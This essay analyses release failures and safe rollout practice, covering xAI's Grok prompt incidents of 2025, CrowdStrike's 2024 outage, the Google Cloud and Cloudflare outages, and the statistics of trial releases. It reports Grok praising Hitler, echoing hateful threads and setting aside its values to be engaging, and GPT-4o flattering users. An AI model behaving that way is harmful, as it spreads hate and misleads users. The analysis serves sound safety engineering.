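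The prompt that xAI published on 15 May also contained an instruction to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. Around the same time, Grok told a user that it was skeptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. Outsiders can't tell whether that instruction, the unauthorized edit or something else produced the reply. But a general instruction to distrust authority also covers well-documented history, and a reviewer could have anticipated the problem by reading it.

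### Sixteen hours in July

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Two days later, the company added several lines to the public prompt. The additions quoted in The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* (2025) include instructions to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided the claims were well substantiated.

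xAI described a second change on 12 July, in a series of posts on X. A Dutch-language website has a copy of the full text under the title *Groks instructies* (2025). The passages that Willison and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quoted at the time match this copy. According to xAI, the company updated code "upstream" of @grok, meaning code that handles a request before it reaches the model. The new code unexpectedly appended a set of deprecated instructions, which are instructions that the company had retired but not deleted. There were eleven of them.

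| Pacific time, July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 July, 4:01 PM | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" line and others to the public prompt |
| 7 July, about 11 PM | A code change appends eleven old instructions to what @grok receives |
| 8 July, morning | xAI notices unwanted replies and starts investigating |
| 8 July, about 3:13 PM | xAI disables @grok on X |
| 8 July, later | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line from the public prompt |
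| 12 July | xAI publishes its explanation and turns @grok back on |

The code change was active for about 16 hours. On 8 July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", a name from a video game, and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were often behind left-wing activism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with this supposed problem, Grok named Hitler. In another reply, it described the methods of the Holocaust with approval. Other users got it to write violent rape stories.

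These replies were public, so many more people could read them than had asked for them. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

xAI wrote that the fault affected no other service based on a Grok model. News reports agree with this as far as they go. People could still talk to Grok in its private tab after the company had disabled the X account, according to Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. The blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, noted that all reports he had seen concerned the public account. Private users may have had similar conversations without posting them, but Grok's worst replies attracted so much attention that someone would probably have shared a private example.

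### How xAI found the three lines

xAI knew that the eleven instructions together had changed Grok's behavior, but most looked harmless. One told Grok to reply in the language of the post, and another told it not to include links. To find out which ones mattered, the company used ablation, which means removing one part of a system to see what that part was doing.

To ablate a prompt, an engineer collects conversations that produced bad replies and reruns them with the complete prompt to confirm that the fault still occurs. The engineer then reruns them with a different single line removed from the prompt each time. A model can give different answers to the same question, so each version needs many runs. If the bad replies become much rarer without a particular line, that line was contributing to them.

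xAI identified three lines in this way. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third began, "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", and told Grok not to repeat what the original post had already said.

xAI attached the clearest effect to the second line. When a thread contained hateful posts, the instruction to reflect their tone led Grok to continue in the same manner when it should have answered responsibly or refused. The company also found that Grok had set aside its "core values" in some cases to make a reply engaging, which fits the third line. It didn't explain separately what the first line did. Presumably that line made Grok less likely to hold back an offensive reply once the other two had pushed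 it in that direction.

Musk had given a similar diagnosis on 9 July, when he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. This resembles the GPT-4o fault of three months earlier, in that both models adapted too readily to the user. GPT-4o flattered a user who had a bad business plan, while @grok took on the views of the extremists in a thread.

xAI published its conclusions from the ablation but no numbers, so it's hard to judge how much each line contributed. The method also has a limitation that matters for the dispute over the cause. Suppose that 20 of 100 test threads produce hateful replies with the full prompt, and only 2 do without the line about tone. The line clearly matters in that prompt. But the test doesn't reveal what the line would do in a different prompt, or whether some other line also had to be present. If two lines do harm only in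 combination, removing either one will fix the fault, and an engineer who tests only one of them could blame it alone.

### Which change was to blame?

Many reporters had settled on a different explanation before xAI published its own. NPR wrote on 9 July that Grok's behavior appeared to stem from the weekend's instructions, and singled out the line about politically incorrect claims. This conclusion was natural because the line was public and recent, and xAI had removed it on the day of the worst posts. The Verge noted in *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise* that the line was still in the published prompt after Grok's text replies had stopped.

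The timing gives xAI's account some support. The company published the "politically incorrect" line about 31 hours before the code change, and the praise of Hitler dates from 8 July, after the old instructions had come back. If the public line had been enough to cause the fault, similar posts would probably have appeared on Monday 7 July. A similar permission returned in the prompt for Grok 4, which xAI launched on 9 July, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. xAI apparently didn't consider the permission dangerous by itself, although a new model may respond differently to the same words.

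But the old instructions can't explain all of Grok's antisemitic replies, because some came before them. Over the weekend, a user asked Grok whether a particular group was putting subversive themes into Hollywood films, and Grok said yes and pointed to Jewish executives. The Verge dates this exchange to before xAI published even the lines of 6 July. Users were asking leading questions, and the reply was milder than those of 8 July, but Grok was already repeating antisemitic stereotypes. xAI updated its public prompts by hand, so it may have been using those lines before it published them.

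thezvi doubted that the line about politically incorrect claims could have had such an effect by itself. Writing before xAI's explanation, he was confident that the same line wouldn't have done this to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He suspected that xAI had also changed the model through training, and quoted another observer, Wyatt Walls, who pointed out that the company had recently removed instructions to treat X posts and search results with caution. A model that trusts X posts more and also imitates their tone would be easy for extremists to lead. xAI, however, wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

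The evidence also partly supports xAI's claim that the appended text was old. The instruction to be "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority was in the prompt xAI published in May. But the sentence about offending politically correct people is the one Willison couldn't find in the published history. If Grok's instructions ever included that sentence, xAI either used it before it began publishing prompts or left it out of the published versions.

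Both sets of lines were apparently in force during the 16 hours, so public posts can't show the effect of each one. xAI could test this by running the same threads with four versions of the prompt: one with neither set of lines, one with only the lines of 6 July, one with only the old instructions, and one with both. If hateful replies were common in both versions with the old instructions and rare in the others, the old instructions would be the cause. If they were common only in the version with both sets, the combination would be the cause. xAI may have run a test like this, but it mentioned only the appended lines.

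The New York Times test can't replace this experiment because it used survey questions rather than hostile threads and relied on published prompts, which presumably lacked the appended text.

The old instructions were probably the immediate cause of the worst posts, given the timing and xAI's ablation. It's less clear that they would have had the same effect a week earlier, before xAI told Grok to distrust the media and make politically incorrect claims.

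### Why the May controls didn't prevent July

xAI had promised its new controls less than two months before the July fault. Platformer had welcomed the publication of prompts but doubted whether the company would follow through. In the event, each control had a gap.

Review was meant to stop employees from editing the prompt without approval. In July, by xAI's account, a code change added the text without anyone editing the prompt. A reviewer who looked only at prompt edits would not have seen the change, and one who read the code might not have realized that it would bring back eleven old instructions. xAI itself published the lines of 6 July, shortly after Musk had announced an improved Grok, so they were very probably authorized, and a reviewer may have been unwilling or unable to reject them.

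Publishing the prompt templates in xAI's public repository let journalists quote and criticize the lines of 6 July by the next day. But it couldn't show readers the appended instructions that @grok was also receiving, because the fault was in the code that assembled the text around the templates.

xAI's record on monitoring is the most disappointing. The code change took effect at about 11 PM, but xAI didn't notice the unwanted replies until the next morning. Even if it first saw them as late as noon, it then left the account running for more than three hours. A team working through the night should have had a good chance of catching the fault earlier, since the replies were public and users were pointing them out. In its statement, xAI referred to monitoring by technical staff and the value of user feedback, but didn't mention the round-the-clock team.

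If xAI had disabled @grok at 9 AM, the fault would have lasted 10 hours instead of 16. Assuming equal use by day and night, exposure would have been more than a third lower. The reduction would probably have been larger, because most people in the United States are asleep for much of the time between 11 PM and 9 AM.

After the July incident, xAI deleted the appended text and reorganized the code. It replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies to check that the fault was gone. It also said it had added monitoring and pre-release checks.

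xAI soon had to fix the prompt again. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and sometimes found the "MechaHitler" meme. When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said. Willison (2025) recorded on 15 July that xAI had changed the prompt to address both problems and published the changes on GitHub with an explanation. This was much closer to what xAI had promised in May.

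### A safer way to change instructions

The simplest improvement is to require two people to approve every change, and to enforce this in software. A written rule wasn't enough at xAI, where somebody circumvented the review in May. The servers should reject any prompt that lacks a second approval, even if the company's owner submits it. The same requirement should apply to code that adds, removes or rearranges instructions. Two-person approval would probably have stopped the February and May edits, but not necessarily the lines added on 6 July, since both people could want the same bad change.

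A second approval takes some time, which matters when a company is trying to stop a fault. The company can limit the delay by letting one person restore the last approved prompt or switch the function off, and requiring two people only for new text. Switching a function off has drawbacks, but it doesn't introduce a new, untested instruction.

Before release, the company should test the full assembled text that the model will receive. Engineers can save this text for a sample of real requests and use a program to compare it with the last approved version. On 7 July, this comparison would have shown eleven unexpected instructions without anyone having to judge their possible effects. Engineers should then test the model on varied conversations, including hostile ones. xAI used the threads from 8 July to check its repair, but it could have written similar threads in advance, because people have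 been trying to provoke chatbots on social networks for years. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after Twitter users got it to post racist and antisemitic statements within a day.

Companies should also delete instructions they no longer use. Programmers sometimes switch old text off but keep it in case they need it later. This is unnecessary if they store their code in a system that records every version, because they can recover deleted text from it. If xAI had deleted the eleven instructions when it retired them, the code change of 7 July could not have appended them.

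Finally, the company needs a log of every change, with the exact text before and after, the time it took effect, the reason, and the names of the people who wrote and approved it. The servers should write this log automatically. Willison recommended that xAI also update its public repository automatically whenever it puts a new prompt into use. When xAI released the code of another product, Grok Build, in 2026, Willison found the prompts but only a single entry in the change history, so readers couldn't see what the company had changed.

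A complete log for July would show when each set of lines took effect and whether the sentence about political correctness had really been in use before. It would also show which wording of that sentence the model received. Outsiders can't tell, because the sentence appears in the copy of xAI's statement once as "You tell like it is" and once as "You tell it like it is".

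## Releasing in stages: CrowdStrike's 2024 update compared with AI updates

xAI's code change of July 2025 added eleven retired instructions to what @grok received, and it did so for every reply at once. If xAI had applied the change to a small share of replies first and checked them, far fewer people would have read the results. Software companies often release code this way. The security company CrowdStrike did so too, but it made an exception for the small data files that it sent out several times a day. On 19 July 2024, one of those files crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to an estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

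The fault in CrowdStrike's update was immediately obvious and very hard to repair, while the fault in OpenAI's GPT-4o update was easy to miss and took about a day to reverse. Comparing them helps show which faults a staged rollout can catch.

### Staged code and unstaged data

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, includes a program called the sensor, which runs on customers' computers and monitors them for signs of an attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company installed new versions of the sensor on its own computers first, then gave them to early adopters, and then offered them to everyone. Customers could also keep some or all of their machines one or two versions behind.

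Between versions, the sensor received data files specifying which patterns of behavior to look for. CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* reports that CrowdStrike sent out 10 to 12 such updates a day and that, before the outage, each went to all customers at once. The company wanted speed because attackers keep changing their methods. As a result, cautious customers who stayed on an older version of the sensor still got new data as soon as everyone else.

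The data files also had weaker checks than the code. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reports that Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, acknowledged this to a House subcommittee in September 2024. Although the files are configuration data and contain no code, as CrowdStrike has stressed, they determine what the code does, so a bad file can do as much damage as a bad program. System prompts similarly direct what a model does, so a bad prompt can do as much damage as a bad model.

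### From a 21st field to a crashed computer

The fault began in February 2024, when CrowdStrike updated the sensor to detect attacks that use named pipes, a Windows mechanism for passing data between programs. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) states that a detection rule of this type had 21 fields, each of which could set a criterion for one piece of information about an event, but the code that collected this information supplied only 20 pieces.

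Nobody noticed the missing value for almost five months, because the 12 automated test cases and the four rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the value.

On 19 July, the fault developed in these steps:

1. CrowdStrike prepared two new rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field.
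2. A checking program compared the rules with their written definition. The definition said that 21 values would be available, so the program approved both rules.
3. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC, and sensors that were online downloaded it.
4. The next time Windows notified the sensor of relevant activity, the sensor collected its 20 values and tried to compare the 21st with the rule.
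5. The sensor kept its values as a list of 20 memory addresses. It read one place past the end of the list, found something that wasn't a valid address, and tried to use it anyway.
6. Windows detected the invalid access and halted the computer.

When an ordinary program makes this mistake, Windows usually closes it and keeps running. But part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can see and block what other programs do. Windows can't safely continue after a fault like this there, so it stops the whole machine and shows a blue error screen.

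A simple check that the requested position was on the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike wrote one on 25 July. It also corrected the number of values, added tests without wildcards, and made the checking program stricter. These repairs all address foreseeable mistakes. CrowdStrike's last finding was that it should release every new rule in stages, which also limits the damage from unforeseen ones.

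CrowdStrike had reason to expect the update to work. Rules of this type had passed a stress test in March, the four earlier releases had worked, and the checking program had approved the new file. But in none of these cases had a sensor looked up a 21st value. OpenAI's offline evaluations of GPT-4o had a similar gap, because the model scored well in mathematics and coding, but those tests didn't measure flattery.

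### Why withdrawing the file did not restart the computers

CrowdStrike replaced the bad file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it, whereas OpenAI took days to replace its bad GPT-4o update. Computers that were switched off or offline during those 78 minutes were not affected. CrowdStrike released the file shortly after midnight in New York, so the American machines still running were presumably often ones that work around the clock, such as those in hospitals and airports.

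Most computers that had already crashed couldn't get the correction. The bad file was still on disk, and the sensor's kernel component loads early in Windows startup to catch malware that also starts early. After a restart, a computer could read the same file and crash again before it connected to the internet and downloaded the good one.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart each affected computer to give it a chance to download the new file before it crashed again. The company recommended using a network cable because a wired connection starts faster than Wi-Fi. If the computer still crashed, somebody had to start it in safe mode, a limited form of Windows meant for repairs, and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, they might also need a recovery key. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike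 update outage* notes that staff had to do this on each machine unless their organization could automate the work.

CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. More than 97% of its Windows sensors were back online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was practically complete by then. Some machines were affected for several days, even though CrowdStrike had offered the file for little more than an hour.

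The 8.5 million computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft said the effects were wide because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals canceled surgeries, and some 911 emergency systems failed. *An Outage Strikes* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025), the record of the hearing at which Meyers testified, includes an estimate by the insurer Parametrix that the outage caused $5.4 billion in losses and affected a quarter of the Fortune 500.

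Representative Eric Swalwell told the hearing that a faulty update from Symantec, another security company, had caused the same blue screens in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates incrementally, moved code out of the kernel, and built a way for computers to return automatically to a working state. Swalwell asked whether CrowdStrike had considered that case when it designed its own process.

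### Releasing in rings

CrowdStrike now releases its detection data in stages too, first to a canary group and then to successive groups it calls rings. After each stage, the company waits for measurements from its sensors and checks them for crashes, slow computers and sudden increases in false alarms. It then either releases the data to the next ring or withdraws it.

The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024) reports that customers can now also choose to be among the first to receive new data or schedule it for later. This protects cautious customers only if others choose to receive the data early. If everybody waited, the first large group to receive a bad file would just receive it later. CrowdStrike can limit this problem by including its own computers in the early rings, as it already did with code.

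Releasing the update in rings would very probably have contained the fault of 19 July. The crash required only the new rule and ordinary activity on the computer. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, and had again taken 78 minutes to respond, about 85,000 computers would have crashed. That would still have been a serious incident, but customers could have repaired that many machines far sooner.

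A crashed computer can't report its own crash, so a company that counts only the error reports it receives may mistake a group of crashed machines for healthy ones. Its monitoring must also count the machines that have stopped reporting.

Staging makes most customers wait longer for protection. If CrowdStrike used four rings and waited two hours after each of the first three, the last customers would get a new rule six hours after the first. That delay is reasonable for most rules. It's harder to accept when an attack is already spreading, and a company may then be tempted to skip the stages. But an urgent change has usually had the least testing, so even a short first stage is valuable. AI companies face the same choice when they edit a prompt to stop a fault that users are already seeing.

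### Two later failures: Google Cloud and Cloudflare

Google had staged its code before the Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025, but the data that triggered the fault spread worldwide within seconds. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page of a company whose checkout and payments were failing, reproduces Google's full incident report, and Willison (2025) quotes parts of it. On 29 May Google had added a feature to the program that checks whether customers' requests are within their limits. The region-by-region release didn't reveal the fault because nothing in it made the new code run. At about 10:45 AM Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. The new code couldn't handle blanks, and the checking program crashed repeatedly in every region. Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, and within 40 they had switched off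 the faulty part with a "red button" prepared in advance. One large region still took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because the programs all restarted at once and overloaded the database. Google promised to release such data in increments from then on.

An outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, interrupted ChatGPT, X and Spotify on 18 November 2025, according to dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare’s Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?*. Cloudflare (2025) traced it to a file that helps its servers distinguish people from automated programs. The company generated a new copy every five minutes and sent it to its whole network. The file normally had about 60 entries, but a change to database permissions added duplicates that pushed it past a limit of 200, and the software that read it failed. Cloudflare was introducing the permissions change gradually,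 which made the fault harder to diagnose. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC. Cloudflare stopped sending new files at 14:24, had most traffic flowing by 14:30, and restored everything by 17:06.

Google and Cloudflare each had a staged process, but it did not cover the data that carried the fault to every machine. An AI company could make this mistake by releasing new weights to 1% of users while editing the system prompt for everyone. The eleven old instructions behind xAI's July 2025 fault sat unused in its systems until a seemingly unrelated change activated them, just as Google's faulty code had not run anywhere until the blank fields arrived. Releasing in stages does not reveal such faults if the faulty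 code or instructions stay inactive during every stage.

### How these faults compare with an AI update

| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Cloudflare, November 2025 | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | To computers online within a 78-minute window | To the whole network, with a new file every five minutes | About a day, after a trial on a small group |
| What users saw | A blue error screen | Mostly error pages | Excessive praise |
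| Could software detect it? | Yes, the computer went silent | Yes, an automated test did so within about three minutes | Only with a test for flattery, which OpenAI lacked |
| Did the system stop? | Yes | Mostly | No, it kept answering |
| Who could repair it? | Each customer, often by hand | Cloudflare | OpenAI |
| What depended on it? | Flights, surgeries, emergency calls | Websites and online services | Advice and everyday work |

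Even new weights, the slowest kind of AI update, can reach far more people than CrowdStrike's file did. In April 2025, ChatGPT had roughly 60 weekly users for every computer the file crashed. The GPT-4o update was released more slowly than CrowdStrike's file, which could have given OpenAI time to stop it halfway, but only if something had alerted the company to the flattery.

A faulty AI update can be harder to notice than CrowdStrike's was. A blue screen shows users that their computer has failed, but a person who gets a flattering answer doesn't see what the earlier model would have written, and may well prefer the flattery. People did notice HH's worst replies, because they were absurd. If an update made a model only slightly more likely to agree with its users, each conversation could look normal, and the change would appear only in a comparison of many conversations.

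Software can tell whether a computer is responding, so almost any canary group with basic monitoring would have revealed CrowdStrike's fault. To detect flattery in a model's answers, a company has to define flattery, build a program that can grade it, and choose how much is too much. AI services also have simpler faults that ordinary monitoring would catch, such as new weights failing to load and servers returning errors.

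When a system that people depend on stops, it causes immediate harm, but it also stops giving wrong results and forces the operator to act. Engineers sometimes prefer a system to carry on. Google, for example, promised to redesign its checking program so that a failed check would no longer block customers' requests. But carrying on can also cause harm. During Cloudflare's outage, its newer software returned errors, while its older software kept running and gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots then turned away many real people. A language model almost always behaves like the older software, producing fluent answers even if its latest training has made its judgment worse, so an operator that wants it to stop has to build a separate check.

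OpenAI could restore the old model for everyone without touching users' computers, which is a major advantage of a hosted system. That advantage is lost if the repair depends on the broken system. Google took about an hour to post its first report because the outage had also disabled the service for publishing reports. A company whose engineers use its own AI model to diagnose and fix faults could have a similar problem after a bad update, so it should keep an earlier version running for them.

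When a chatbot fails, most people can wait or open another one, but a hospital can't replace its security software in a morning. This difference shrinks when a business builds a model into its own product, because its customers then depend on a model they didn't choose.

### Would each company's method have helped the other?

If CrowdStrike had run a trial like OpenAI's, with the new file on a small number of computers and the old one on the rest, the computers with the new file would have crashed. The company would have noticed this without any clever measure of quality and stopped the release.

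If OpenAI had released its GPT-4o update through rings like CrowdStrike's, and had judged each ring by the same user ratings it used in its A/B test, the update would probably have passed every ring, as it had passed the test, and reached all users a few days later. If OpenAI had measured sycophancy in the first ring, the staged release would very probably have caught the problem.

CrowdStrike could also have a fault like GPT-4o's. If a new rule made the sensor miss a type of attack, the computers would keep running, false alarms might even decrease, and every ring would look healthy. The company might learn of the fault only when an attacker got through. Its rings are well suited to catching a repeat of July 2024, but the measurements it has described would do little to reveal missed attacks.

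Grok's fault of July 2025 falls between the two. xAI's code change reached all of @grok at once, like CrowdStrike's file, and many of the resulting posts were so plainly hateful that simple software could have flagged them. If xAI had applied the change to 1% of replies overnight and scanned them for praise of Hitler, it would have had a fair chance of finding the problem by morning. CrowdStrike would have had a better chance of catching its fault, because computers with the bad file crashed during ordinary use. Grok's fault depended on the thread, so @grok could answer many harmless questions normally before somebody drew it into a hateful one.

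### When an AI update would be more like CrowdStrike's

A faulty AI update is more like CrowdStrike's when the model takes actions as well as writing answers. An AI agent may have permission to edit files, send emails, change customer records or make payments in an organization's systems. The model runs on its maker's servers, so the maker can restore the earlier version. But the maker can't retrieve an email or recover a file that the organization never backed up. Each organization would have to repair its own systems, as CrowdStrike's customers did.

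Suppose that 20,000 organizations each give an agent 50 tasks a day, and an update makes it do something harmful in one task out of 1,000. That would cause 1,000 harmful actions a day. If the maker takes two days to notice and withdraw the update, there will be about 2,000 harmful actions, spread across roughly 1,900 organizations.

Such a fault would be worse than CrowdStrike's in one respect, because the organizations wouldn't know which of them it had affected. A crashed computer is easy to notice, but a wrong bank account number in a supplier's record looks like any other number, so all 20,000 organizations would have to search through two days of work. The fault would be hard to detect, as in the GPT-4o case, and laborious to repair, as in the CrowdStrike case.

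AI products such as OpenAI's "dots" have begun to move in this direction. Their similarity to the CrowdStrike case depends on what each customer allows them to do. An agent that only drafts emails for a person to send is still much like a chatbot, but one that sends emails itself at thousands of companies, running on a model its maker can replace overnight, would carry much the same risk as CrowdStrike's sensor.

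Agents have one advantage for staged rollouts, because software can count actions more easily than it can evaluate advice. During each stage, the maker could compare how often the new and old versions delete files, change permissions or attempt payments, and investigate any large difference before expanding the rollout. This would catch an agent that had started deleting ten times as many files, but not one that sent a payment of the right size to the wrong account.

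The maker should also expand the release by whole organizations rather than individual users. If it picks 1% of users at random, a company with thousands of employees will almost certainly have some in the first stage, and one bad action by the new version can damage files that everybody there shares. Picking 1% of organizations instead keeps the other 99% unexposed until the next stage. During the first stage, the maker can have the new version ask a person before doing anything the organization couldn't undo.

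## How large and how long a trial release must be

The number of people who must try a new version before the operator can find a fault depends mainly on how rare the harm is and whether the old version also caused it. Medical researchers use standard calculations of this kind to decide how many patients should try a treatment before others get it.

Take an invented chatbot with 500 million weekly users. All the rates in the examples about it are invented too.

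### Rare harms that the old version never caused

Suppose an update to this chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 100,000 each week in a way that never happened before, such as by deleting their files without permission. A single confirmed case would show that something was wrong. After a full release, the fault would harm 5,000 people a week.

If the operator first tries the update on 10,000 people for a week, the chance of at least one case is

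1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 10%

About nine times out of ten, the trial would find no cases. With 300,000 people, the chance of at least one case rises to 95%.

In practice the operator doesn't know the true rate. It knows only that nobody among n users came to harm, and wants to know how high the rate could still be. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, answer this by finding the rate p at which a clean trial would have only a 5% chance:

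(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n the solution is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than 5% of such trials would have no events. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30.

A clean week with 10,000 users therefore can't rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would affect 150,000 people a week after full release. A clean week with 300,000 users lowers that limit to 5,000 people a week. A company with only 200,000 users couldn't run a trial that large even by releasing to everyone.

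These figures also hold only if the operator learns of every case. If only 1 victim in 20 reports the harm, the operator needs 6 million users for a 95% chance of hearing about at least one case. Even a canary group of 1% of the hypothetical chatbot's users, or 5 million people, would be slightly too small. About 50 of them would be harmed in a week, and two or three would report it.

An operator can also look for rare failures without exposing users to them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues measured how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each of many test prompts, even when that chance was tiny. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of prompts, so the researchers could extrapolate from at most 1,000 prompts to as many as 90,000. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the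 true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The method requires test prompts that resemble what users will ask, and the researchers tested it on Claude models that are now old.

### Harms that the old version caused too

Most faults in a chatbot's answers are matters of degree. The old version sometimes flattered people too, so one flattering reply in the trial doesn't prove that the update made the problem worse. The operator has to show that such replies have become more common.

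Suppose the share of harmful conversations rises from 0.10% to 0.12%. If the invented chatbot handles 500 million conversations a day, that is 100,000 more harmful ones every day. To plan a trial that can detect the rise, the operator first chooses two numbers:

- The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when the two versions are equally good. The usual choice is 5%.
- Power is the chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The usual choice is 80% or 90%.

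Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number of conversations needed with each version:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. With rates of 0.10% and 0.12%, n is about 430,000.

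In groups of that size, the operator would expect about 430 harmful conversations with the old version and 516 with the new one, a difference of 86. Chance alone typically moves the difference by about 30 in either direction. To keep false alarms down to 5%, the operator has to disregard differences smaller than about 60. Even if the new version really is that much worse, the observed difference will fall below this threshold one time in five. Reducing that to one time in ten (90% power) takes about 580,000 conversations per version.

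The number needed depends heavily on the size of the rise, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample.

| Rise in harmful conversations | Conversations needed with each version |
|---|---|
| 0.10% to 0.20% | about 23,500 |
| 0.10% to 0.12% | about 430,000 |
| 0.10% to 0.11% | about 1.65 million |

Real trials need more conversations than this. People can't read 430,000 conversations, so a program has to grade them, and programs make mistakes. If the grader catches every harmful conversation but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, false flags will outnumber real cases by about ten to one. The operator then needs about 4.4 million conversations per version to detect the same rise. Conversations with the same person also tend to resemble each other, so ten from one user provide less information than one each from ten users. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated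 Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, warns against using formulas for independent observations on such data.

Published advice on language models tends to give percentages. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using a new prompt for 5–10% of traffic at first and monitoring it for 24 to 48 hours. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting new versions at 1–5% while monitoring error rates and how often the agent hands a conversation to a person.

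Whether that is enough depends on how busy the service is. On a service with 100,000 conversations a day, a 10% release yields 20,000 conversations in 48 hours. If the rate of harmful conversations rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, the operator would see about 24 of them instead of the expected 20, a difference that often arises by chance. The invented chatbot would collect 430,000 conversations from 1% of its traffic in about two hours.

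Two hours would still be too short, because people ask different things at work, in the evening and at weekends. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have done little formal work on using canary releases for models while the incoming data is changing. Running both versions at the same time keeps such changes from distorting the comparison, and running them for at least a week covers the normal variation in what people ask.

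### How much exposure the stages save

Suppose one operator releases a faulty update to everyone immediately, while another releases it to 1% of users for a day, then to 10% for a day, and then to everyone. One can measure exposure in full-population days, each equivalent to every user having the faulty version for one day.

If both operators need two days to notice the fault regardless of how many users have the new version, the immediate release has an exposure of 2. The staged release has an exposure of 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11, about 95% less. Detection could take two days at either scale if staff review a fixed sample of the new version's conversations and finish on the second day.

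If the operator notices a fault only after a fixed number of complaints, however, releasing in stages does not reduce users' total exposure up to that point. A release to one percent of users produces complaints at a hundredth of the rate, so the operator notices the fault much later. The stages help only afterwards, by limiting how many people have the fault while the operator responds.

The table adds one day for the operator to respond, during which the operator holds the release at its current size. In each sum, the first figure is the exposure before the operator notices and the second is the exposure during the response.

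| When the operator notices | Immediate release | Staged release |
|---|---|---|
| After two days at any scale | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.11 + 0.10 = 0.21 |
| After the complaints from 0.05 full-population days | 0.05 + 1 = 1.05 | 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 |
| After the complaints from 2 full-population days | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

In the second row, the operator notices the fault after 72 minutes with an immediate release and after nearly a day and a half with a staged one. The staged release is still much better because only a tenth of users have the fault while the operator responds. In the third row, complaints are so rare that the fault passes through both stages and reaches everyone, and staging has no benefit.

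An operator should therefore look for harm in the first group of users rather than wait for complaints. Harm from flattery is harder to find than crashes like CrowdStrike's.

Releasing updates in stages also delays good ones, and a fixed schedule, such as the seven-day one Apple's App Store offers developers, delays them as much as bad ones. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposes setting a budget for harm before the release and using the results to set the size of each stage. Its algorithm chooses the largest group that keeps the chance of exceeding the budget below an agreed limit.

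In a simplified example, an operator will accept at most 200 extra harmful conversations during a trial and assumes that the update causes at worst 1 extra per 1,000, so it can start with 200,000 conversations. If the new version does no worse there than the old one does in a comparison group of the same size, the true excess is probably below 0.2 per 1,000. If so, the first stage caused at most 40 extra harmful conversations. That leaves 160, which allows 800,000 conversations in the next stage. A bad first result would have made the next stage smaller or ended the trial.

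### Looking at the results early, and when to stop

Operators want to check a trial as the results come in, so that they can stop a harmful version early. But the 5% significance level applies to a single test at a planned time. Chance differences between two groups grow and shrink as data accumulates, and every look is another opportunity to catch one at its largest. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* gives the total risk of a false alarm when researchers apply the 5% threshold at each look:

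| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

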